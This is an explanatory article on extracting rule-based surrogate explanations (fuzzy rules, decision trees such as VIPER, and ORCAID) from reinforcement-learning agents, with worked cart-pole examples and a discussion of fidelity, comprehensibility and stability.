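# Rule-based surrogate explanations for reinforcement-learning agents: fidelity, comprehensibility and stability

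## Learning agents, if-then rules and surrogate explanations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. Researchers have used it to play Go and StarCraft, control robots and run communication networks. Most of these agents store what they have learned in a neural network, which people cannot read like a set of instructions. One solution is to fit a short list of if-then rules to the trained agent's behaviour. People read these rules, called a rule-based surrogate explanation, instead of the network. The rules are often fuzzy, meaning that they use words such as "low" and "high" with gradual boundaries.

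### A pole on a cart

Cart-pole, a small test problem, is enough to introduce the terms. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent has to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. At every step the agent observes a state, which here consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. *Basic Usage*, part of the manual for Gymnasium, a public library of such problems, gives an example in which the pole leans 0.023 radians (a little over one degree) to the right and is slowly tipping further.

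The agent answers each state with an action. There are only two, push left and push right, and the force is always the same size. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, every step earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12° from upright, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the total reward of an episode, so in cart-pole it simply counts the steps for which the pole stayed up, and 500 is a perfect score. (Many learning algorithms work with a discounted return, in which later rewards count for somewhat less.)

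A policy maps states to actions. It can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the return. A common type of agent is the deep Q-network (DQN). Its neural network takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action, which estimates the return if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value.

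Anyone can print out the weights of such a network. The network multiplies the four inputs by some of these weights, adds up the products, applies a nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. But no single weight represents anything like "the pole is falling", and each weight's effect on the action depends on all the others. Even a network for a toy problem can have a great many weights. In *BASIL*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025) compared their method with a DQN trained on cart-pole that had more than 30,000 parameters. People call a policy a black box when it is this hard to interpret, and *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists this among the barriers to using such agents in healthcare, driving and finance.

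A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original agent, called the teacher. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for extracting rules from agents with continuous actions, defines the task as finding, for a given policy π, a small policy π̂ whose actions are close to those of π. Such a surrogate maps each state to an action, but does not explain the combined effect of the teacher's actions over a whole episode or how training produced them.

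### Fuzzy rules, worked by hand

The rule "IF the pole leans right THEN push right" and its mirror image for the left can be applied only once "leans right" and "leans left" are defined. With an ordinary set, a pole either leans right or does not, whereas with a fuzzy set it can lean right to any degree between 0 and 1. A membership function gives the degree for every possible value. These functions are often bell-shaped (Gaussian), as in the cart-pole rules in *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Gevaert, Peck and Saeys, 2022). A Gaussian function has a centre, where membership is 1, and a width, which sets how quickly membership falls on either side.

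Suppose "leans right" has its centre at +12°, where the episode would end, and a width of 12°. Its membership function is then exp(−((x − 12)/12)²) for an angle of x degrees, and "leans left" has the same shape around −12°. A pole leaning 3° to the right belongs to "leans right" to the degree exp(−(9/12)²) = 0.57 and to "leans left" to the degree exp(−(15/12)²) = 0.21. A perfectly upright pole belongs to both at 0.37. The angle is known exactly, so these degrees are measures of how well the words fit it, not probabilities.

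A rule's firing strength is the degree to which a state satisfies the rule's "if" part, or antecedent. Our two rules have one condition each, so at 3° their firing strengths are 0.57 and 0.21. When a rule joins several conditions with AND, the usual method multiplies their degrees. For example, the first rule might read "IF the pole leans right AND swings right" and the second "IF the pole leans left AND swings left". If the pole is still at 3° but swinging back to the left, "swings right" might hold to degree 0.1 and "swings left" to degree 0.8. The firing strengths are then 0.57 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.17, so the rule for pushing left is now stronger, even though the pole still leans right.

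Several rules fire at once in nearly every state, so their outputs must be reduced to one action. One method takes the action of the rule that fires most strongly. With the original one-condition rules at 3°, the rule for pushing right fires at 0.57 and the rule for pushing left at 0.21, so the cart goes right. The other method averages the rules' outputs, weighted by firing strength. If a push to the right counts as +1 and a push to the left as −1, the average is (0.57 − 0.21)/(0.57 + 0.21) = 0.46. This is positive, so the cart again goes right.

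Following the strongest rule and averaging the rules always give the same direction when two opposite rules fire, but they can give different directions when three fire. If one rule for pushing right fires at 0.5 and two rules for pushing left fire at 0.3 each, the strongest rule pushes the cart right, while the average is (0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3)/1.1 = −0.09, which pushes it left. The same rules can therefore describe two different policies, so a rule set has to include the method for combining its outputs. A reader who doesn't know the method can predict the wrong action.

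The "then" part of a rule, the consequent, comes in two main forms. In a Mamdani rule, named after the engineer Ebrahim Mamdani, it is a word, as in "IF the temperature is low THEN the output is high", and the word again stands for a fuzzy set. To produce a number, the standard procedure cuts off each consequent set at the height of its rule's firing strength, combines the truncated shapes and takes their centre of gravity. If "push right" is a set that rises in a straight line from 0 at no force to 1 at full force, and "push left" is its mirror image, firing strengths of 0.57 and 0.21 give a centre of gravity of about +0.25, compared with +0.46 for the plain average. In cart-pole only the direction of the push matters, so the action is the same, but a controller that could vary its force would push about half as hard.

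A Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) rule has a number or a linear formula as its consequent. The +1 and −1 above were the simplest kind of TSK consequent. A formula such as "push with a force of 0.05 times the angle" makes each rule a small controller for one region of states. TSK rules are easy to fit to data because their output is a smooth function of all their parameters, so the training methods of neural networks apply directly. However, the consequent of each rule is no longer expressed in words.

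Gevaert and colleagues fitted TSK rules to a cart-pole DQN and needed only two. Each rule's consequent is a pair of numbers representing the Q-values of the two actions. One rule outputs 2.88 for left and −1.70 for right, so it favours pushing left. Each condition also has an importance weight, and the method raises the condition's membership degree to the power of that weight before multiplying the results to get the rule's firing strength. In this rule, the velocity of the pole's tip has weight 1.0, while position and angle have 0.07 each. If a state satisfies the position or angle condition only to degree 0.2, that condition contributes 0.2 to the power of 0.07, or 0.89, which barely lowers the firing strength. In practice, therefore, the firing strength depends almost entirely on velocity, which our hand-made pair of rules leaves out in favour of the angle.

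In rules with sharp thresholds, a condition either holds or fails, with no degrees. Shahnazari and colleagues search for ordered lists of such rules, in which the first rule whose conditions all hold determines the action. In a cart-pole run they describe as typical, the search ended with a single rule, which pushes right if the angle is above −0.02 radians and the angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. It reached the full return of 500. Its two comparisons are easier to carry out than the exponentials above, but a pole at −0.019 radians and one at −0.021 can get opposite pushes. Fuzzy rules make this change gradual when the action is a quantity, such as a steering angle. They can't do so in cart-pole, because the agent must choose one of two pushes and the choice still has to switch at some point.

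### Surrogates and agents made of rules

Fuzziness aside, that single rule differs from Gevaert and colleagues' pair because it is the agent itself, whereas their rules imitate another agent. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) describes these as the two prevailing routes to an explainable agent. One is to build the agent from a readable model, and the other is to train a neural network as usual and then distil its policy into a surrogate. Anyone who understands the rules of a rule-based agent understands its policy, but even a perfectly clear surrogate can misrepresent the policy of the network it was distilled from.

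Agents made of fuzzy rules are the older idea. The first ones, including GARIC and fuzzy Q-learning, were meant to speed up learning by starting from knowledge that human controllers could already put into words. Readable policies were a secondary benefit. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) points out that these methods assumed experts could supply the fuzzy sets and rules by hand.

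Rule-based surrogates are still comparatively scarce. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) sorted more than 250 works published up to 2024 and found 54 with policies that are readable by design, 12 of which use rules (four fuzzy, eight in first-order logic). Of the 34 works on surrogates, 17 use decision trees and two use if-then rules. The count of two is somewhat low because the survey omits Gevaert and colleagues, but trees still clearly outnumber rules. Much of what is known about how rules behave and how people read them therefore comes from agents whose own policies are rules, and it applies to surrogates only where fidelity to a teacher does not matter.

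A surrogate is useful when somebody already has a trained agent and wants to know what it does, because a new agent built from rules, however good, would not tell them. In 2022 there was also a practical reason to prefer surrogates. Gevaert and colleagues tried replacing the neural network in the DQN algorithm with a fuzzy controller, which failed to learn a satisfactory policy on any of their three test problems, including cart-pole, even with two or three times as many rules. That reason has since weakened. In *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, Shankar, Louw and Cohen (2025) trained fuzzy controllers directly with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy itself in small, limited steps. On cart-pole, their agents reached a return of 500 with zero variance after 20,000 updates. The earlier failure probably had more to do with DQN than with fuzzy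 rules, though cart-pole is an easy problem and success there is little evidence of success on harder ones.

### Four criteria from 1995, and a fifth question

The criteria for judging rules extracted from neural networks long predate deep reinforcement learning. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) set out four: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) gives the usual working definitions, all written for networks that classify examples. Fidelity is the share of test examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer, and accuracy is the share on which the rules give the correct answer. Rules are consistent if extraction under different training sessions leads to the same classifications. Comprehensibility is measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

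Bewley observes in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent* that accuracy has no direct counterpart for agents, because no answer key lists the correct action for each state. The closest equivalent is the return that the rules collect when they control the cart. But return measures success at the task, whereas a surrogate is meant to imitate the teacher. If the teacher occasionally drops the pole and the surrogate never does, the surrogate has the better return but conceals a fault that a reader would want to find. Zhou made the same point about classifiers and concluded that anyone who wants to understand a network should drop accuracy from the list of criteria and keep fidelity.

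Consistency needs a narrower definition too. Zhou's definition lets the network vary along with the rules and compares only the rules' outputs, so two rule sets could count as consistent even if they were worded quite differently. For someone who reads the rules as an explanation, the useful test is to extract rules repeatedly from one fixed policy and measure how similar the rule sets are.

The number of rules and conditions is also a rough guide to comprehensibility. Shahnazari and colleagues' cart-pole policy is one rule with two conditions, about as short as a policy can get, yet they describe it incorrectly. They say the rule acts when the pole's angular velocity is positive, but the threshold is −0.30, so it also pushes right while the pole is swinging slowly to the left.

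The four criteria apply to rules extracted from a network that has finished training. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) cites a list of criteria by Taha and colleagues that also includes "adaptability", the ability to modify the extracted rules after further training has updated the network. For an agent that keeps learning while people rely on its rules, a fifth question is whether rules that matched the policy when they were extracted are still valid.

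## Extracting fuzzy rules from an agent's recorded decisions

Extraction starts with a record of decisions, each pairing a state with either the teacher's action or its Q-values for all the actions. The next steps are to choose fuzzy sets for each input, combine them into antecedents, fit a consequent to each antecedent, and remove conditions and rules that make little difference. Methods vary in how much of this a person decides in advance. In the grid method, a person defines the fuzzy sets and the data determine only the actions. In the method that Gevaert and colleagues designed for deep Q-networks, a person chooses the number of rules and training determines nearly everything else.

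### Whose states go into the record

The simplest way to collect a record is to run the teacher and log what it does, but a good teacher visits few kinds of state. If a cart-pole agent always keeps the pole within 2° of upright, its log has no entries for a pole leaning 8°. Rules fitted to that log can agree with the teacher on every entry and still give an arbitrary action at 8°. This is harmless while the teacher controls the cart, but once the rules control it, one late push can tip the pole into states the log doesn't cover, where more errors follow.

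The alternative is to let the student (the surrogate being built) control the cart and look up what the teacher would have done in each state the student reaches. Gevaert and colleagues do this with a student that takes a random action with a small probability, such as 0.05, and otherwise follows its current rules. They chose this approach because it had produced better results in earlier work. They tentatively suggest that a deterministic teacher keeps to the same paths, while a student's policy changes during training and so leads to a wider range of states.

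Some methods collect states by running both the teacher and the student. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), the teacher acts in the first round and the student acts in later rounds, but the teacher's actions serve as the correct answers throughout. An optional weight emphasizes states where the worst action would greatly reduce the teacher's return.

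Another option is to keep the teacher's runs but change the mix of states. Every episode passes through the states near its start, so these can dominate the fit. *ORCAID*, whose rules have sharp boundaries, therefore groups the visited states into clusters, draws cluster centres with equal probability, shifts each one slightly at random and queries the teacher there. With inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, shifts with a standard deviation of 0.15 were enough. Drawing states evenly from the whole state space would cover rare states too, but the number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) also widens the teacher's record, using "Noisy Oracle Rollouts", before fitting a shallow decision tree.

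The choice of states matters because a surrogate with two or four rules can't match the teacher everywhere, and fitting favours the states that are most common in the record. A surrogate that has to run the system needs to be fitted to the states it will encounter. The teacher's own states are better for explaining only what the teacher does in normal operation, because the few rules then don't have to cover situations the teacher never enters. The surrogate's states are also useful for explaining how the teacher would react to a disturbance.

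### The grid method

Wang and Mendel (1992), in *Generating fuzzy rules by learning from examples*, gave the classic method for turning numerical data into fuzzy rules. They divide the range of every input and output into fuzzy regions and generate a rule from each data point, using the regions in which its values have the highest membership. Two points can produce rules with the same antecedent and different consequents, so they assign each rule a degree, the product of its point's memberships, and keep the rule with the higher degree. The remaining rules can then be combined with rules written by human experts in a single rule base.

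Hisao Ishibuchi's group at Osaka Prefecture University instead formed every possible combination of labels first and let all the data points contribute to every rule. The version described here is from *Learning fuzzy rules from iterative execution of games*, by Ishibuchi, Sakamoto and Nakashima, in which simulated traders update their rules after each round of a market game. For a fixed record of decisions, the method works as follows.

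1. For each rule and each recorded state, multiply the state's memberships in the rule's fuzzy sets. The product is the state's compatibility with the rule (the same quantity as the firing strength).
2. For each rule and each action, add up the compatibilities of all the states in which the teacher chose that action.
3. Make the action with the largest sum the rule's consequent. If two actions tie for the largest sum, the rule has no effect.
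4. Compute the rule's certainty grade: the largest sum minus the average of the other actions' sums, divided by the total of all the sums.

A rule's certainty grade is 1 if every compatible state has the same action, and 0 if there is a tie. To choose an action in a new state, the method multiplies each rule's firing strength by its certainty grade and takes the action of the rule with the largest product.

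Six invented cart-pole decisions illustrate this, using only two inputs, the pole's lean and its swing. Membership in "leans right" rises linearly from 0 at 10° left to 1 at 10° right, and membership in "swings right" rises linearly from 0 at 50° per second left to 1 at 50° per second right. The "left" sets are mirror images of these, so each input's two memberships add up to 1. In the first row, the pole leans right to degree 0.8 and swings right to degree 0.8, so its compatibility with the rule that has both conditions is 0.64.

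| Lean, swing per second | Teacher's push | Leans right, swings right | Leans right, swings left | Leans left, swings right | Leans left, swings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6° right, 30° right | right | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 2° right, 10° right | right | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 4° left, 30° right | right | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 6° left, 30° left | left | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
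| 2° left, 30° left | left | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 4° right, 40° left | left | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Sum for pushing right | | 1.24 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Sum for pushing left | | 0.19 | 1.11 | 0.31 | 1.39 |
| Consequent | | right | left | right | left |
| Certainty grade | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

The first rule's grade, for example, is (1.24 − 0.19)/(1.24 + 0.19) = 0.73. All four rules push in the direction the pole is swinging, whichever way it leans, so they might seem to reduce to "push the way the pole swings".

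That summary is not quite accurate, because the push also depends on each rule's certainty grade. Suppose a pole leans 2° to the right and swings left at 5° per second. The rule for "leans right, swings left" fires most strongly, at 0.33, and calls for a push to the left. The rule for "leans right, swings right" fires at 0.27 and calls for a push to the right. Multiplying these strengths by the rules' certainty grades gives 0.14 and 0.20, so the cart goes right, although a reader who ignored the grades would predict left.

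The grades are easy to misread because they measure how far the compatible data agree, regardless of how much data there is. A rule in a remote corner of the grid, with sums of only 0.02 and 0.001, rests on almost no evidence but gets a grade of 0.90, higher than any in the table.

A seventh decision shows how the grid method differs from Wang and Mendel's recipe. Suppose the teacher once pushed left when the pole leaned 1° right and swung right at 5° per second. The resulting rule has degree 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30, less than the 0.64 from the first row, so Wang and Mendel's recipe discards it and keeps no record of the disagreement. The grid method also keeps the same consequent, but the certainty grade falls from 0.73 to 0.43. Wang and Mendel's recipe can also let one strongly compatible but untypical decision determine a whole rule, whereas the sum in the grid method reduces its influence.

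A person chooses the fuzzy sets in the grid, and Ishibuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose theirs ad hoc. The exact shape of the sets mattered little in their game. Traders earned almost the same payoff when the sets overlapped less, and slightly less when sharp intervals replaced the fuzzy sets.

The size of the grid is a much bigger difficulty. With two labels per input, n inputs need 2^n rules, which is 16 for cart-pole's four inputs, 32 for five and 1,048,576 for twenty. With three labels, such as "low", "medium" and "high", five inputs need 243 rules and twenty need about 3.5 billion. Nobody can read a list that long, and no realistic record of decisions could provide meaningful evidence for most of its rules.

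Ishibuchi, Murata and Nakashima (1999), in *Linguistic Rule Extraction from Numerical Data for High-dimensional Classification Problems*, limit the number of rules by first screening for promising candidates. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines the better solutions, then picks a small set of rules that classify well and have few conditions. Wang and Mendel's method never produces more rules than there are data points, though several thousand decisions could still produce a very long list. Clustering lets a person set the number of rules beforehand. Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, use clustering for a lunar-lander agent, as did Gevaert and colleagues four years earlier.

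### Distilling a deep Q-network into a few rules

Gevaert and colleagues run the trained network and store each state with the network's Q-values. In cart-pole, each entry has six numbers, four for the state and a Q-value for each of the two actions. They then fit a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the entries as overlapping bell-shaped clouds and estimates the centre and spread of each. Each cloud becomes one rule, so asking for two clouds gives two rules, however many inputs there are. The state part of a cloud's centre gives the centres of the rule's fuzzy sets, the spread gives their widths, and the Q-value part of the centre becomes the rule's consequent.

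Distillation starts from these rules. The student acts as described above, and after each step the algorithm compares the student's outputs with the teacher's on 64 stored states and adjusts all the parameters slightly by gradient descent. The comparison has to be sensitive to small differences, because the Q-values of a good and a bad action are often close.

Suppose the teacher's Q-values are 10.0 for left and 9.8 for right. Such numbers are usually turned into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each number by the sum of the exponentials. This gives 0.55 and 0.45, almost an even split. Gevaert and colleagues first divide the teacher's Q-values by a "temperature" τ of 0.1, which widens the gap from 0.2 to 2 and gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. They apply the ordinary softmax to the student's outputs and measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler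 divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the teacher's probabilities and q the student's.

The divergence is 0 if the student also has probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, 0.33 if it gives both actions equal probability, and 1.52 if it reverses the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher's Q-values are instead nearly equal, at 10.00 and 9.98, a student with 0.12 and 0.88 has a divergence of only 0.54. Training therefore corrects the rules most strongly where the teacher's Q-values differ clearly, and penalises disagreement less in states where either action would do.

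This loss depends only on the gaps between the student's outputs, and nothing ties their level to the teacher's estimates of return. The numbers in the finished consequents are therefore best read as strengths of preference. For example, in mountain car, another of the test problems, each step gives a reward of −1, so no return can be positive, yet one of the distilled rules gives pushing left a value of 4.61.

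Two penalties in the loss make the rules easier to simplify. The first pushes the importance weights of a rule's conditions towards 0, except for the largest, which is always 1. The second grows when two fuzzy sets for the same input have nearly the same centre but different widths, because such sets are hard to tell apart and hard to merge.

After training, the algorithm merges fuzzy sets whose Jaccard index, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, exceeds 0.95. Two equally wide bell-shaped sets merge only if their centres differ by less than about 5% of their width, or roughly half a degree for sets 12° wide. A merged set takes the average centre and width of all the sets that went into it, and can merge again. The algorithm then deletes conditions with an importance weight below 0.01, which barely affect the firing strength.

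Gevaert and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole, mountain car and lunar lander, with 50 distillation runs for each. They plot the median and quartile returns without tabulating them, and report that the returns nearly match the teacher's.

| Task | Inputs used in the example rules | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 of 4 | 2 | Fast convergence, after about 10 episodes |
| Mountain car | 1 of 2 | 2 | Fast convergence, after about 5 episodes, with more variable returns |
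| Lunar lander | 6 of 8 | 4 | Matches the teacher in about half of the cases |
| Lunar lander | 6 of 8 | 6 | Matches the teacher more consistently |

Mountain car gives the most readable rules. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb the right-hand one. The two rules use only velocity, and in effect they accelerate the car in whichever direction it is already moving. Lunar lander was harder. Two of its inputs record whether a leg touches the ground, and since they can only be 0 or 1, they produced degenerate fuzzy sets. Leaving them out gave the best results. Gevaert and colleagues concede that even the four-rule lander policy is hard to summarize intuitively, though it shows that vertical velocity and angular velocity matter most.

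All of these results are returns, so they don't show how often the student and the teacher choose the same action. The mountain-car agent has a third action, not pushing at all, which the two rules never select. If the teacher sometimes selects it, the rules are wrong in those states, even if the car climbs the hill well when it follows them.

Distillation worked, whereas direct training inside DQN had failed even with more than three times as many episodes. Compact rules can also be learned without a teacher to imitate. *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Hein, Hentschel and colleagues, 2016) used recorded data to build a simulation of the system and searched for fuzzy rules that performed well in it. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) obtained compact, well-performing fuzzy controllers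 for cart-pole from recorded data. Both results add to the evidence that the failure came from DQN and not from the small number of rules.

Shankar and colleagues' PPO-trained controllers also solved cart-pole without a teacher, but they are weaker evidence for this. Shankar and colleagues copied the design from *Reinforcement learning with Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy systems* (Zander, van Oostendorp and Bede, 2023), in which the four cart-pole inputs first pass through a neural network. The 16 rules receive the network's 127 features instead of the pole's angle or velocity, so a person can't read their conditions as statements about the cart.

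### Rules about images

The same obstacle arises when an agent sees a screen instead of a few named quantities, because a rule such as "IF pixel 4,017 is bright" explains nothing. Gevaert and colleagues restrict their method to inputs that are meaningful on their own. In *Fuzzy Centered Explainable Network for Reinforcement Learning*, Ou, Chang and colleagues (2023) instead write the rules in terms of a network's features and convert those features back into images.

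Ou and colleagues' agent plays Atari games. A small transformer compresses each frame into a list of features, and each fuzzy rule has a centre in this feature space. A rule's firing strength is the average of its memberships, because a product would shrink to almost nothing over many features (a hundred memberships of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003). A second network, the decoder, learns to reconstruct frames from their features. Given a rule's centre, it draws the scene for which that rule fires most strongly, so the rule can be read as "IF the screen looks like this picture THEN move left". At first the decoder often lost the small objects that matter most, because a large static background dominates the reconstruction error. They corrected this by giving more weight to the parts of the frame that the transformer attends to.

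In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks, they trained an agent with ten rules. They list every rule's firing strength and consequent for one frame, in which the ball is falling towards the lower left. Rule 8, whose picture shows the ball at middle left and the paddle in the right-hand corner, fires at 0.94 and has a value of 6.91 for moving left. Rule 2 fires at 0.78, but its values are close to zero. The paddle moves left, almost entirely because of rule 8, since the averages of the rules' values, weighted by firing strength, are 1.63 for left, 1.41 for fire, 0.88 for doing nothing and 0.25 for right.

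The pictures alone are less reliable than this example suggests. Each caption names a single action, but the rule's values for the actions come from a linear formula and vary from frame to frame. Rule 8 is captioned "left". In another frame that Ou and colleagues analyse, the scene closely matches the rule's picture and the rule fires at 0.93, but its value is 3.52 for "fire" and 1.74 for "left", and the agent chooses "fire". Someone who had studied the ten captioned pictures would have predicted the wrong action.

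The pictures did help diagnose a problem in Seaquest, a submarine game with 18 actions. Most of the ten pictures showed objects on the left of the screen, which suggested that the rules covered too few situations. Ou and colleagues raised the number of rules to 45, which made the list more than four times as long. The agent's reward rose far above that of a standard PPO agent, which the ten-rule version had only equalled. Across Breakout, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, their agent earned more reward than two other explainable agents after 10 million training steps. *Explain Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Fuzzy Rule Reconstruction* (2023) describes a closely related design that also uses if-then rules and a network that draws their patterns.

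These rules are part of the agent and are trained with it, so they are not a surrogate. Much of the recent fuzzy work takes this approach. *Enhanced-FQL(λ), an Efficient and Interpretable RL with novel Fuzzy Eligibility Traces* (Jalaeian-Farimani, Xiong and Bascetta, 2026) trains a fuzzy rule base in place of a neural network for continuous control. In *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (Qin and Zhao, 2026), the fuzzy rules only estimate how good an action is, while a neural network chooses it. The explanations come from a separate layer of "behaviour modes" inside that network, so reading the fuzzy rules alone would not let a person predict where the robot will go.

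## Decision trees, logical rules and written rules as surrogates

Decision trees are the most common surrogates for reinforcement-learning agents. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the pole leans more than 2° to the right, and the results lead to a leaf that specifies an action. People can apply these sharp conditions without computing degrees of membership, and software can check them. The main weakness of trees is their long lists of rules, which several of the alternatives below are designed to shorten.

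### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known method, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted policies with properties that software could prove, and readability was not their main concern. For a teacher with Q-values, VIPER works as follows.

1. Run the teacher for several episodes and record each state with the teacher's action.
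2. Give each recorded state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a). This is the return the teacher expects from s if it acts as usual, minus the return it expects if it takes the worst action first.
3. Draw a training set from the record, choosing states with probability proportional to their weights.
4. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at a threshold on one input.
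5. Let the new tree control the system for several episodes, add the states it reaches to the record with the teacher's actions for them, and go back to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in cross-validation.

Without the weights, this is DAGGER, an older imitation method. If the teacher's Q-values in a cart-pole state are 10.0 and 9.8, the state's weight is 0.2. If they are 10.0 and 2.0, the weight is 8, so the state is 40 times as likely to enter the training set. When there are more than two actions, the weight can overstate how much a mistake matters. With Q-values of 10.0, 9.9 and 0, the weight is 10, even though choosing the second-best action instead of the best would lower the expected return by only 0.1.

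Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with a hypothetical corridor. The teacher walks left and, just before the end, takes a side exit to a large reward. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with the teacher at every step but one, yet misses the exit and earns nothing. A second surrogate, which always walks right, disagrees at almost every step but reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end. Counting disagreements favours the first surrogate, while adding up the reward lost through them favours the second. The second is the better choice if the surrogate has to do the teacher's job, but it is a poor explanation of the teacher because it gets almost every step wrong.

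Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule, with the conditions along the way joined by AND. Suppose a tree tests whether the pole swings right and, if it doesn't, whether it leans more than 6° to the right. The three rules are "IF it swings right THEN push right", "IF it does not swing right AND leans more than 6° right THEN push right" and "IF it does not swing right AND does not lean more than 6° right THEN push left". Exactly one rule applies in any state, so a reader doesn't need a method for combining outputs, as they would with fuzzy rules. A tree with n nodes, counting both tests and leaves, has (n + 1)/2 rules.

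| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return | Nodes | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, while moving the cart right | 200 | 200 | 3 | 2 |
| Toy version of Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 | 16 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 | 385 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 | 4,879 |

The weights made a large difference in Atari Pong, where DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) nevertheless shows that VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their performance. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one can always list the conditions behind a single action, but people can't do the computations of a deep tree themselves. The method also depends on how well a tree suits the teacher, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021)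 warns that the extracted tree performs poorly if the fit is bad. (*MAVIPER* (2022) adapts VIPER to several agents.)

Sharp rules make a surrogate easier to verify. The toy Pong tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree to force a safer action there, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, so someone who read the faulty tree as an explanation would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network. Proofs and counterexamples about a surrogate therefore apply only to the surrogate.

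### Why constant leaves need so many rules

In the cart-pole example, the TSK consequent sets the force to 0.05 times the pole's angle, so the force rises linearly from −0.6 at −12° to +0.6 at +12°. A single TSK rule represents this line exactly, while a tree with constant leaves can only approximate it with steps. To keep the error within 0.05, each leaf can cover a force range of at most 0.1, so the tree needs 12 leaves. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of leaves.

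The difference grows quickly with more inputs. Suppose the force is 0.05 times the angle plus 0.01 times the angular velocity, and the angular velocity ranges from −60° to +60° per second. The TSK rule needs one more coefficient. The tree has to divide the states into rectangles, and the largest rectangle that keeps the error within 0.05 measures 1° by 5° per second, so the tree needs 24 × 24 = 576 leaves. A third input with the same influence would raise the number of leaves to 46,656.

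This probably explains much of the length of the half-cheetah tree, which has to output continuous joint torques. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* classifies VIPER as a method for discrete actions only. However, Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah result shows that a regression tree can imitate a continuous policy, although the tree is too long for anyone to read.

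They also tried the obvious remedy, a linear formula at each leaf, on a cart-pole with variable force. A tree with one question and two such leaves kept the pole up for all 200 steps. It was trained to imitate a controller calculated from the equations of motion. Such a tree amounts to a set of TSK rules with sharp boundaries.

### Slanted conditions for continuous actions

*ORCAID* combines linear leaves with conditions that compare a weighted sum of several inputs to a threshold. One such condition can describe a whole slanted boundary, which an ordinary tree has to approximate with a staircase because it tests one input at a time.

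To find a condition, the algorithm draws a boundary through a few randomly chosen states, fits a separate linear formula to the teacher's actions on each side and measures the remaining error. It does this for many random boundaries, and if the best one still leaves too much error, an evolutionary search adjusts it. The algorithm stops splitting a region when a single formula is accurate enough, when too few states remain or when it reaches a set depth. It then removes inputs that contribute little and merges neighbouring regions that one formula fits almost as well as separate ones.

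For a mountain car with continuous acceleration, this gives two rules that perform as well as the teacher. If any of three conditions holds, the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4, where x is the car's position. Otherwise it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where v is the velocity. If both inputs run from 0 to 1, as in the method's definitions, the first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the conditions determine the direction of the acceleration and the formulas determine only its strength. *ORCAID* gives this rule set a size of 16, counting five coefficients in the conditions, five in the formulas and six uses of a condition.

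The experiments cover nine tasks, of which the largest is half-cheetah, with 17 inputs and six torque outputs. ORCAID's rules achieved at least as much reward as ordinary trees and two other rule learners, RuleFit and Cubist, except in half-cheetah, where Cubist was ahead by a margin too small to be conclusive. ORCAID's rules also matched the teacher's actions most closely overall. Cubist came second, but its rule sets were always larger than ORCAID's.

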